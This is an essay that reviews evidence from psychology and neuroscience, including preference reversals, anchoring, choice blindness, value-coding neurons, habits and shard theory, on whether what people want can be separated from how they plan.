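If k is about 0.86, the price of A is 550. The same k gives 388 for B, close to the 400 the student named. B's price is nearly right because its prize is close to its value, which leaves little room for error. Lichtenstein and Slovic favour this kind of explanation. In their first experiment, participants priced $ bets an average of $3.56 above expected value and P bets an average of 7 cents below.

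Alternatively, one can keep the planner rational and let the reward depend on the question. The student then values A at 385 and B at 386 when choosing, but A at 550 and B at 400 when pricing. The student takes the better bet in the first case and reports honest values in the second. This is the device of adding context to the state, with the question as the context. At least one student described something like this, telling the experimenters that the worth of a $ bet had changed when it "wasn't being compared with something".

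In a third description, the reverse of the first, the prices are right and the student's choices are biased towards whichever bet is more likely to win.

| Description | What A and B are worth | Source of the reversal | Which ticket to give the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, biased pricing | 385 and 386 | Too little adjustment from the prize | B |
| Reward depends on the question | 385 and 386, or 550 and 400 | The student's wants change | No answer until someone picks a question |
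| Fixed reward, biased choosing | 550 and 400 | Attraction to the likelier win | A |

The second description predicts nothing without a rule for how the question changes the reward. One such rule is that prizes count for more, by a fixed factor, when people name prices. With a rule like this, the second description makes much the same predictions as the first, and the remaining disagreement is over whether to call the extra weight on prizes a want or an error.

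Another of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments gives reason to doubt that choices measure preferences more cleanly than prices do, because people neglected a different feature of the bets in each task. The experiment used 49 pairs of bets, matched for expected value within each pair, and asked people how much they would pay to play. The larger the prize in the $ bet was relative to the prize in the P bet, the more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio had no relation to choices (−0.03). The number of people who chose the P bet rose steeply with the extra loss in the $ bet (a correlation of 0.82), while bids hardly responded to that loss. Someone who compared average payoffs would have shown neither pattern.

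### Which assumption fails

The student's answers might form a circle, in which case no ranking could fit them. To check, one could offer the student a choice between bet A and 500 points for certain. If the student takes A, the answers are circular, because the student prefers A to 500 points, prefers 500 points to 400, values B at exactly 400, and prefers B to A. If the student takes the 500 points, the choices form a consistent ranking, and the price of 550 for A was higher than the lowest sum the student would really accept for it.

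Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that reversals come mainly from a failure of procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference produce the same ranking, rather than from circular preferences or violations of the independence axiom. The main failure is that people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. Their explanation is that a prize and a price are both amounts of money, so people give the prize more weight when they have to answer with a price. The same idea led them to a new kind of reversal, in preferences about when to receive a payment.

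People's choices may still follow a consistent ranking, but this shows that researchers can't assume the easiest method will reveal it. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already warned that utility functions inferred from bids or choices should be treated with suspicion, because the inferred function is likely to change with how people are asked to respond.

Their results also make utility theory hard to defend on technical grounds. Someone who pays to play a bet wins the prize minus the price, so the theory allows some reversals between choices and buying prices, but none between choices and selling prices. Yet people reversed more often when selling than when buying.

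Practice and markets seem to reduce preference reversals. Collins and James report that Cox and Grether achieved such a reduction in 1996. If people's answers become consistent with experience, that could equally mean that they had a ranking all along and needed practice in expressing it, or that the practice gave them one.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In preference reversals, people give two orderly sets of answers that disagree. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) looked at whether even one orderly set of answers comes from preferences people already had.

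In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average shop price of about $70. The students first wrote whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, and a random procedure made some of the answers binding. Although the digits have nothing to do with the value of the products, students with above-median numbers offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the rest, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

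The students agreed much better on how the products ranked. Over 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. So the anchors left some rankings intact, but these were easy comparisons between products of the same type. The order was less steady across types. The fifth of students with the lowest anchors offered slightly more for the chocolates than for the trackball, while the fifth with the highest anchors offered clearly less for the chocolates. With only about 11 students in each fifth, that difference could be chance.

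The effect on money matters more if the ranking is supposed to be complete. A student who would pay $16 for a keyboard would rather have $30, while one who would pay $56 would rather have the keyboard. If an irrelevant number determines how much a student would pay, then the student had no settled ranking of the keyboard against $30 before the experiment. This counts against the third claim, that the ranking exists before anyone asks, at least where money is one of the options.

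Ariely and colleagues explain how arbitrary answers can look so orderly. Suppose a student whose number ends in 25 would find any price from $5 to $30 acceptable for the ordinary wine, and any price from $10 to $50 acceptable for the rare one. That range doesn't determine whether to buy the ordinary wine at $25, but the student has to answer and, for whatever reason, says yes. The student then treats that answer as a precedent. If the ordinary wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, so the student later prices both above $25 and in the right order. If the student had said no, the prices might have been just as well ordered but much lower.

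People could have stable likes and dislikes and still find it hard to predict what a keyboard will do for them, so Ariely and colleagues designed the second experiment to remove that uncertainty. They first played 132 people a harsh 30-second noise through headphones, so that everyone knew what they would be putting a price on. They then asked some people whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Over nine trials, everyone named the payment they would require to hear noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for the 10-cent group and 44 cents for those who had heard no price. According to the paper, the gap did not shrink as people gained more experience with the noise.

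Later work has made the anchoring effect look smaller and less dependable. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, tried to replicate the original findings and interpreted their results as a failure to do so. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, write that anchors reliably affect estimates of facts, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but that studies of their effect on preferences have had inconsistent results. Maniadis’s meta-analysis of 53 studies found a moderate overall effect on prices, smaller than the early studies reported, and whether payments were real made no discernible difference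 to the effect.

The threefold gap for the keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how far an arbitrary number usually moves people. A moderate effect still counts against the view that people look up a stored price, since an irrelevant number should not change that price. It is less of a problem for the view that people have a fairly narrow range of acceptable prices and pick one when asked.

### Preferences made while answering

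Slovic developed these findings into a general account in which people often construct a preference while answering a question or making a choice. Decision researchers illustrate this idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. In Slovic's account, preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches, because they are not settled until the person answers or chooses.

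On this account, people can use the same facts about two bets and still rank them in opposite orders, depending on whether they are asked to price the bets or choose between them. Someone pricing a bet needs a starting point, and the prize is an obvious one because it is already in dollars. Someone choosing between two bets can compare them feature by feature, probability with probability and loss with loss, without giving either a total value.

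It also explains why people's judgments of an option can depend on what else is on offer. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment in which people assessed two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw the candidates separately rated the first more highly, apparently because a number of jobs is harder to judge on its own than a conviction. People who saw them side by side could easily compare the job numbers, and they preferred the second. The ranking can reverse in this way without anyone changing their mind about employment or drunk driving.

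People construct preferences partly from attitudes they already have. In this example, they presumably wanted jobs and disapproved of drunk driving throughout. Knowing this would teach an observer a good deal about them, but the observer couldn't treat those attitudes as the real reward and everything after them as the planner, because a reward function also has to specify how much one thing counts against another. These trade-offs, such as 4,000 jobs against a conviction or a minute of noise against 50 cents, changed with the question.

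### Defending a choice one did not make

If behaviour is ambiguous, one could ask people why they chose as they did. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested how much such explanations can be trusted. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

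Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned only in the interview afterwards raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to catch than swaps between similar ones. People who had unlimited time to choose did somewhat better, but still caught no more than 27 per cent of swaps at the time, even when the faces were dissimilar.

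Most of them readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, so those features can't have been reasons for the original choice. A few described the face they had actually chosen, as if they had kept part of their original intention after the swap. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

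This experiment alone provides little evidence about whether preferences are stable. The participants did not choose again, so they may have steadily preferred the face they first chose and not checked which photograph they were holding. The stakes were also tiny, and both faces belonged to strangers. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the mechanism and do not doubt that people can form detailed intentions. But the experiment does suggest that a fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence about what led to it. For the same reason, asking people to explain which answer reflects what they want is a weak way to settle the argument over bets A and B.

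### What a consistency test can show

Economists have a general method for testing whether a set of choices fits any ranking. For example, a shopper might spend £10 on each of two days. On Monday apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. Four apples and two loaves would have cost only £8, so the shopper apparently prefers the first basket. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves, though Monday's basket would have cost only £8. If more food is always better, no ranking of baskets fits both days.

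We can also measure how inconsistent the shopper is. Suppose we count a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than some fraction of what the shopper spent. Below 80 per cent, neither basket counts as rejected and the conflict disappears, so the shopper scores 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent.

Any behaviour fits some planner-reward pair, but the shopper can still fail this test because the test assumes a rational planner and a ranking that depends only on what is in the basket.

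Passing a consistency test is evidence that a utility function describes someone's choices, and that function may predict the next choice well. It is weaker evidence that the person had those preferences beforehand. Ariely and colleagues point out that people who remembered every earlier choice and cared about being consistent would never contradict themselves, even if their earliest choices were arbitrary. Suppose one listener sees "10 cents" on a screen and asks for a low payment to hear the noise, while another sees "50 cents" and asks for more. If each then asks for proportionally more for longer noises, both would look perfectly consistent, even though their prices differ because of the number they first saw.

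Demand that falls as prices rise is even weaker evidence of stable preferences, because it doesn't show that people have preferences at all. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 point that if shoppers picked at random from everything they could afford, they would still buy less of a product, on average, when its price rose.

### When people see the contradiction

People who reverse their preferences often regard the reversal as a mistake to correct, which is further evidence for a single ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money and pointed out the inconsistency. If a student was not persuaded, the experimenter called the choices irrational, and if that also failed, described how to take the student's points without ever playing a bet.

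In this scheme, the experimenter would sell bet A for 550 points to the student who priced A at 550 and B at 400. The student prefers B, so they would swap A for B. The experimenter would then buy B back for 400. The experimenter would now have both bets and 150 of the student's points, and could start over.

Six of the 11 students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this scheme. These nine may have had a consistent ranking all along and expressed it badly. But they could have revised their answers just as readily if they had no ranking until the interview, since the interviewer pressed them harder and harder to change. Wanting to be consistent also doesn't determine which answer to change, because a student can remove the contradiction by lowering the price of A, raising the price of B or choosing A after all.

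The other two students refused to change anything, insisting that their original answers expressed how they felt about the bets. Another participant agreed that the answers were inconsistent but was not much troubled. This student had used "two different models", one for valuing a bet and one for picking the better bet, and thought both were sound enough for betting.

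## Does the brain keep what it wants apart from how it plans?

Someone who prices bet A above bet B and then picks B might store a value for each bet and distort it when naming a price, or might store no value for either. Their answers would look the same in both cases, so researchers have turned to the brain. They record from neurons while an animal chooses. They also change what an animal wants and test whether its behaviour changes as it would if the animal had a separate planner.

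### Neurons that follow what a juice is worth

Suppose a monkey is equally happy with one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. On the common-currency view, which is popular among neuroscientists who study economic choice, the monkey's brain gives each offer a number on a single scale and picks the offer with the larger number. The two offers would then get the same number, although they taste different.

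Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, respond much as this view predicts. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups in monkeys choosing between juices. The firing rate of "offer value" cells varies linearly with how much one of the available juices is worth to the monkey. "Chosen juice" cells reflect which juice the monkey picks, and "chosen value" cells reflect how much that juice is worth. In people, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varies with how much they will pay for a food in an auction, according to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*.

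The orbitofrontal cells also seem to carry little information about the movement that obtains the juice. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compared two regions in the same animals, which chose by making eye movements that took more or less effort. Orbitofrontal neurons reflected the value of each offer, adjusted for that effort, but not the eye movement. Neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, further back on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, reflected the eye movement but not the offer values. This is roughly what we would expect if the brain worked out values in one place and actions in another.

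Recordings alone do not show that an animal uses these signals, so Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues switched off a similar area in mice choosing between juices (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020). The relative values the mice placed on the juices changed erratically, and their choices became more variable.

So the orbitofrontal cortex matters for choice, but this doesn't yet show that values are separable from planning, because an experimenter can't predict erratic changes. The region may also do some of the choosing. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that it helps compare options, which would be part of the planner's role.

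### Making the food worthless

An older method comes closer to editing the reward alone. It fits an account of choice that *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes as influential in cognitive science. In this account, the brain combines beliefs about what actions lead to with a reward function. For example, a person might believe that opening the fridge gives them a 90 per cent chance of finding chocolate, and their reward function might give 10 to chocolate and 0 to an open fridge.

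In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive away from the lever, for instance by pairing it with lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces food. If the rat now presses less, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that the lever gives food and that the food is bad. The test withholds food because the rat could otherwise learn to press less from tasting the bad food after each press, without any separate record of what it wants.

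Moderately trained rats press a lever less after the food it delivers becomes less valuable to them. I think this is the best evidence that what an animal wants can be separated from how it plans, because the experimenter changes the food's value, leaves the rat's knowledge of the lever alone, and predicts the new behaviour. A planner that is indifferent to reward can also fit this behaviour, as it can any other, but only after the behaviour has been observed.

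The method depends on knowing that the reward has changed, and feeding an animal until it is full doesn't guarantee that. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press for food and then let one group eat its fill. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones while pressing produced nothing, but stopped after a few trials once it produced food again. According to Rigoli, these rats had only ever eaten the food while hungry, and had to taste it on a full stomach to learn that it was worth little to them in that state. Ordinary trial and error could also explain why they stopped, since unwanted food now followed each press. If Rigoli is right, an experimenter who assumed that the meal had changed the reward would have wrongly concluded that the rats were ignoring what they wanted.

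A means of getting food can also become something an animal works for in its own right. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005), which Rigoli also describes, rats learned that a cue came before sugar water, which the experimenters then paired with illness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become rewarding in itself. But the rats could instead have been acting on an out-of-date prediction that the cue meant something good, and their lever presses would look the same either way.

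### Reward as a trainer of wants

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, has proposed a broader division. In his account, a mostly innate steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem supplies reward and contains drives such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for status. A learning system, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world from experience. It also learns to predict how the steering system will respond to each thought, so after one good slice of cake, the thought of cake becomes attractive.

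In Byrnes's account, reward trains what a person wants but is not the same as what they want, an idea that shard theory shares. The account therefore does not simply put a reward function in one part of the brain and a planner in another. Byrnes says he has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure that it would cause intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him almost unmoved, because reading about a drug does not train the brain as taking it does. An agent that planned to get as much reward as possible would be tempted by the description alone. Wants can also outlast the reward that trained them. A person who first acted with integrity to win approval may still want to when there is no chance of being caught acting otherwise.

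R could therefore be either the innate reward or the learned wants. Byrnes thinks the steering system can change some plans at once, as when nausea makes even the idea of cake unpleasant. But a general change in what the steering system rewards would change many wants only through new experience. The learned wants guide a plan at the moment of choice, and they belong to the same system that plans.

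This account is a proposal based partly on introspection, and some parts have better support than others. There is good evidence that people have innate drives beyond bodily needs. Rigoli cites studies in which very young children seek bonding and joint attention in every culture investigated. But this evidence doesn't establish whether the boundary between reward and learned wants is where Byrnes puts it.

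### Choosing without looking up a value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that people can work out the value of things when they need to, but doubt that people usually make choices this way. Value here means a number for how much an item is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and does not depend on what else is available.

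A person choosing between flats could compare the rents, take the cheapest if it is clearly cheaper, and otherwise compare the sizes. Hayden and Niv report that people in laboratory studies tend to look up one feature for all the options before moving to the next feature, whereas adding up a score for each option would call for looking up all of one option's features first. They add that simple rules of this kind reproduce many of the known oddities in how people choose between gambles.

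A process without values can still produce signals that look like values. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, each scout checks only three or four of about twenty relevant features, and checks them badly. The better a site seems, the more strongly the scout signals for it, and scouts for different sites then compete for followers. A scout's signal correlates weakly with the site's quality, even though no bee has worked out how good the site is.

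Hayden and Niv suspect something similar in the orbitofrontal recordings. In a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other and found that many neurons reflected the difference in value once the second appeared. These responses look more like the result of a comparison than its inputs.

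A defender of common currency can answer that neurons adjust to the range of offers. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* found that the slope of an offer value cell's response is inversely proportional to the range of values available. Suppose the best offer of grape juice is worth 4, the best offer of apple juice is worth 10, and each produces the maximum firing rate in its own cells. A grape offer worth 2 and an apple offer worth 5 would then both produce half the maximum, and a brain that compared the raw rates would treat them as equal. But changing the range did not change the animals' preferences in the experiments, so something in the decision circuit must correct for the adjustment. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to say that the cells reflect preferences among the available options, though they acknowledge that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) found more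 stable responses.

Their deeper objection would apply even to perfect recordings. To show that a neuron reflects value and not merely preference, an experimenter needs a case in which the two differ. But experimenters infer value from preferences, so they have no independent measure of value to compare with the neuron's activity. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore applies to brain recordings too, because a researcher must still assume which signals count as wanting.

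Hayden and Niv suggest a way to test whether neurons encode amounts of value. If they do, two cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one cue that promises 0.2 ml. The response should also stay the same if the experimenter makes an option more popular just by showing it more often. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tested the first prediction. The evidence was unfavourable to the second, because orbitofrontal activity changes when experimenters alter preferences by methods that shouldn't affect an item's worth.

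They also describe how an animal could learn from reward without learning what each option is worth. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation overall, and the actor holds a tendency to take each action. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the tendency to take it rises. For example, if four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the tendencies may end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then behaves perfectly, but the actor contains no record that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. If the third lever breaks, the actor's tendencies don't favor any of the remaining levers.

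People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 800 people learned about pairs of symbols by trial and error. The prize was 1 point in some pairs and 10 in others. One symbol in each pair gave the prize 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Participants later chose between the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75 points on average, and the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5. They chose the 10-point symbol only 42 per cent of the time.

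An actor that had learned to favour one symbol and avoid the other would make this mistake without storing any values. So would a learner that rescaled each prize to the range of its pair, because both prizes would then count as 1, and the symbols would be worth 0.75 and 0.25. Molinaro and Collins prefer to change the reward itself:

felt reward = ω × (1 if the choice was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × points.

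The weight a person puts on reaching the goal of choosing well, ω, averaged 0.56 in this experiment. Across seven datasets, the model explained people's choices at least as well as rescaling did. This is some evidence about which model predicts best, but whether the 42 per cent reflects a bias or a real wish to beat the alternative still depends on what one counts as part of the planner and what as part of the reward.

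### Habits

*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* recounts that animals with extensive training also keep performing the trained action after the reward has been devalued.

One explanation contrasts two ways of learning, which *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* illustrates with a mouse in a maze. A model-based mouse thinks about how to reach the room with the tastiest cheese, while a model-free mouse repeats actions that were rewarded before. The model-free mouse stores a single number for each action, which combines how good the outcome was with how reliably it came. A lever with the number 8 might give a food worth 8 every time or a food worth 16 half the time. Because the mouse stores no separate value for the food, the lever's number doesn't change when the food becomes worthless.

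Researchers often use the two-step task to find out how much people rely on each kind of learning. In a typical version, a person first chooses between a left and a right symbol. The left one leads to a red screen about 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the right one does the reverse. On that screen, the person chooses again and may win money, with odds that change gradually over time.

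Model-free and model-based learners tend to respond differently when the left symbol leads, against the odds, to the blue screen and the person wins. A model-free learner will tend to choose left again, because choosing left won money. A model-based learner will tend to switch to right, because right is more likely to lead back to the blue screen. People typically show a mixture of the two patterns. The task gives an idea of how much of a person's behaviour comes from the kind of planning that could pass a test of separability, but it isn't such a test, because nobody changes what the money is worth.

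Some habits may not involve value at all. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* notes that the psychologist Edward Thorndike, known for the principle that animals repeat what is rewarded, also proposed that people repeat what they have done before regardless of reward. Hayden and Niv cite a model by Miller and colleagues (2019) as one that does not use valuation. In a simple model of this kind, each action has a strength between 0 and 1. Every time the person takes an action, its strength moves a tenth of the way towards 1 and the strengths of the alternatives move a tenth of the way towards 0, whatever the outcome. Twenty repetitions take an action from 0 to about 0.88. Reward may have prompted the first few repetitions, but the action's strength does not record it.

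In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent choices in training led to stronger habits later, and these habits were largely unrelated to the usual value-based measures.

| How the animal chooses | What it stores | What it does once the food is worthless |
|---|---|---|
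| Model-based planning | What each action leads to, and what each outcome is worth | Stops, if it knows that the food is worthless |
| Model-free learning | One value for each action | Continues until pressing has brought bad results |
| Repetition | How often it has taken each action | Continues until another action takes over |

In practice, the boundary between wanting and planning is less sharp. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts an action that used to earn it. Weakly devaluing the reward, such as by letting people eat their fill, did not affect the response to the cue, but strongly devaluing it substantially disrupted the response. An action that seems unaffected by what a person wants may therefore still change if the want changes enough.

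There is therefore good evidence for separability when an animal plans its actions from knowledge of their outcomes, provided it has learned what those outcomes are worth to it in its present state. Separability fails for well-practised habits, at least when the outcome's worth changes only modestly. The same rat can show both patterns a few weeks apart while pressing the same lever for the same food.

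One could keep the division between planner and reward by counting all of training as part of the planner. If a model-free rat had been given a different reward throughout training, it would have formed different habits, which a theorist could predict. But an observer who inferred a reward function from those habits would learn what was rewarded during training, which may be a poor guide to what the rat wants now.

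### Where the reward comes from

Even a perfect planner needs something to plan for. A programmer can give a game-playing program its score, but nothing in nature scores an animal's actions. Its own brain has to determine what the taste of an apple or the feel of an embrace is worth. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. Evolution may have built in the answer for hunger and fatigue. But a hamburger is also worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. A model can account for hunger by including it in the state, but Juechems and Summerfield find it harder to treat moods and moral attitudes as part of the environment.

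They propose that reward is progress towards a set point, much as a heating system works towards a target temperature. The animal's internal state has one coordinate for each need, and d is the distance from that state to the desired one. The reward for a step is the distance it removes:

R(t + 1) = d(t) − d(t + 1).

Suppose someone is three units short of water and one unit short of food. With straight-line distance, d is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces d to 2.24, for a reward of 0.93, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3, for a reward of 0.16. The next two units of water bring rewards of 0.82 and 0.41. The distance formula makes water worth more to a thirsty person, and each further drink worth less, without a separate rule for either.

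Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire set points for things like money and status. They cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when customers are plentiful. In a brain-imaging experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This shows that the brain can track an imbalance when it matters, but because the experiment paid people to keep the animals balanced, it doesn't show that people have a set point for wealth.

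Theories of this kind have long had trouble explaining why animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and why they drink saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people do some things purely because they like them. Where the theory does hold, a set point could pass a separability test, because moving it would change behaviour predictably without changing the rule for reducing the distance to it. This doesn't explain how people acquire the set points they were not born with.

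### Choosing what to want

Gershman proposes that agents select their own reward functions by looking for goals that will turn out better than they currently expect. An agent that always picked the most rewarding goal would settle on something easy and nearby and never leave it.

For a goal g, the reward R is 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. Let V be the total future reward that the agent would really get by pursuing the goal, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, and let V̂ be the agent's own estimate of V. At each step from a state s to the next state s′, the prediction error is

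δ = R(s) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s).

In words, this is the reward just received, plus the discounted value the agent now expects, minus the value it expected a moment ago. A goal's score U is the expected sum of all future prediction errors:

U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V − V̂.

As long as the agent's estimates stay fixed in the meantime, every estimate after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to the true value minus the agent's first estimate of it. If a maze is worth 0.8 to the agent and the agent's estimate is 0.3, the maze scores 0.5. Once the agent has mastered the maze, its estimate is also 0.8, the score is 0, and the agent moves on to something else. The agent also can't easily cheat by valuing everything highly, because it would come to expect high values and the errors would vanish.

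Gershman supports the idea with experiments on play by Chu and Schulz (2023). They told some four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. They invited other children to play a game to get the pencil, and those children tended to jump for a higher one. Gershman interprets this to mean that children choose strange goals but pursue them efficiently. If so, the instruction changed the goal but not the planner. But jumping is efficient only if the child wants to jump, and the main evidence that the children wanted to jump is that they did.

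The proposal is also not yet a practical algorithm, and Gershman leaves open whether it can predict the goals people choose. If it is right, an agent has a separable reward while it keeps a goal, but over longer periods the reward depends on the planner. The estimates the agent learns while pursuing one goal help determine which goal it chooses next, so teaching it more about mazes would change what it wants.

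### Values in the way a person divides up the options

A reward function needs a list of states and actions to give numbers to. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that some of a person's values are already in that list. She imagines a woman who grew up keeping kosher and later became an atheist. The woman no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch, she still asks which of the two to have. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might end up with a different lunch.

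Aronowitz argues that the way people divide up their options comes from language, culture and past commitments as well as from what they value. For example, French speakers watching a video are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changes direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion. Revising every division whenever a value changed would also take a lot of mental work. In a machine, by contrast, the divisions can simply reflect the reward. An engineer who wants a robot to escape from mazes can look for the simplest map that still produces good plans, and the reward then explains why the map includes paths and leaves out the colour of the hedges. Aronowitz concludes that people's divisions contain information about their values that their current rewards don't supply, and that the divisions are part of what they value.

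The research on events supports her claim about where the divisions come from much better than her claim that the divisions are values. Noticing a change of direction is not obviously a way of caring about anything. Someone who wants to keep all the values in the reward function can say that the divisions belong to the planner and that the woman's question is a leftover habit.

In another of Aronowitz's examples, a man who cares about birds is buying windows and compares single with double glazing. He knows that a visible coating matters much more for birds' safety than the number of panes, but he doesn't think to sort the windows that way. Getting him to compare coatings would change what he buys, but giving birds more weight in his reward function would not. If the way he divides up his options belongs to the planner, he cares fully about birds and makes a mistake. Aronowitz thinks that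 if he regularly overlooks what matters to birds, he is ambivalent about them, and he could resolve this either by paying more attention or by caring less. A separability test would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect him to buy the same windows after any change to his rewards.

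## Are values better described as habits of thought tied to contexts?

Perhaps the man who forgets about birds when he buys windows learned to care about them in other situations, such as filling a feeder. In 2022, the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which treats all of a person's values this way. They define a value as an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. The context includes the person's thoughts and mood as well as their surroundings. A shard is a group of these values that grew out of similar rewarding experiences.

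The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain. Genes set its broad layout but leave most of the fine wiring of the cortex close to random. The brain builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense next. A few simple innate circuits produce reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it.

### A child and a pouch of juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with an innate circuit that produces reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. At first she has no model of the room. She happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and drink from it, and the reward makes her more likely to grab the next pouch she sees within reach. This is only a reflex, so it doesn't help her when the juice is behind her.

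Later she has a rough model of the room that includes things she can't see. One day she turns round and sees the juice, which triggers the old reflex. The reward now also strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. After many such episodes she can carry out longer sequences of actions. Eventually she learns to plan in a crude way, because thinking about where a movement would lead has also tended to come before reward.

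By then the baby has other shards, perhaps one for the company of a friendly adult, and they can favour different plans. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans, meaning that shards make some plans more likely to be chosen, not that they are little people in the head. If the baby keeps turning towards the juice and then back towards the adult, she gets neither, and learning tends to remove this dithering.

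The juice shard favours plans that she expects to lead to juice, which are not always the plans that would produce the most reward. This is because the reward strengthened the thoughts that came before it, and those were about juice. Suppose someone offers her, as an adult, a wire in the brain that would stimulate the sugar circuit directly. She would expect to drink less juice with the wire, so the juice shard would weigh against accepting it. Byrnes's indifference to cocaine has a similar explanation.

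### Wanting juice and knowing how to get it

It is hard to say which part of this child is her reward function. The innate sugar circuit is a separate part, but it trains her wants and does not describe them. The juice shard is closer to what she wants, but it consists of tendencies to turn round, reach and plan in particular situations. She learned the value of juice together with how to get it, from the same rewards, and her ability to plan grew out of those tendencies.

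Her knowledge of the world may still be separate from her values. Pope and Turner think that shards share one model of the world, so what she learns about the room while looking for juice can also help her find the adult. One reader suggested that each shard has its own small world model, because people remember different things in different moods. If so, her knowledge would also be divided according to what she wanted when she acquired it.

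This account could explain constructed preferences, since two ways of asking a question could activate different shards. It also explains why people hide biscuits from themselves. On the podcast AXRP, Pope argued that someone with one fixed utility for eating an Oreo and another for fitness would weigh them up and have no reason to hide the packet. On his view, the shards active when the person plans the week favour hiding it, because seeing it would activate a different shard.

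But a single reward with a biased planner fits this case equally well. Someone who wants only to be fit, and knows that they give in to biscuits they can see, would also hide the packet. The behaviour counts against a perfectly rational planner with fixed tastes, which is much easier to refute than the general division into a planner and a reward.

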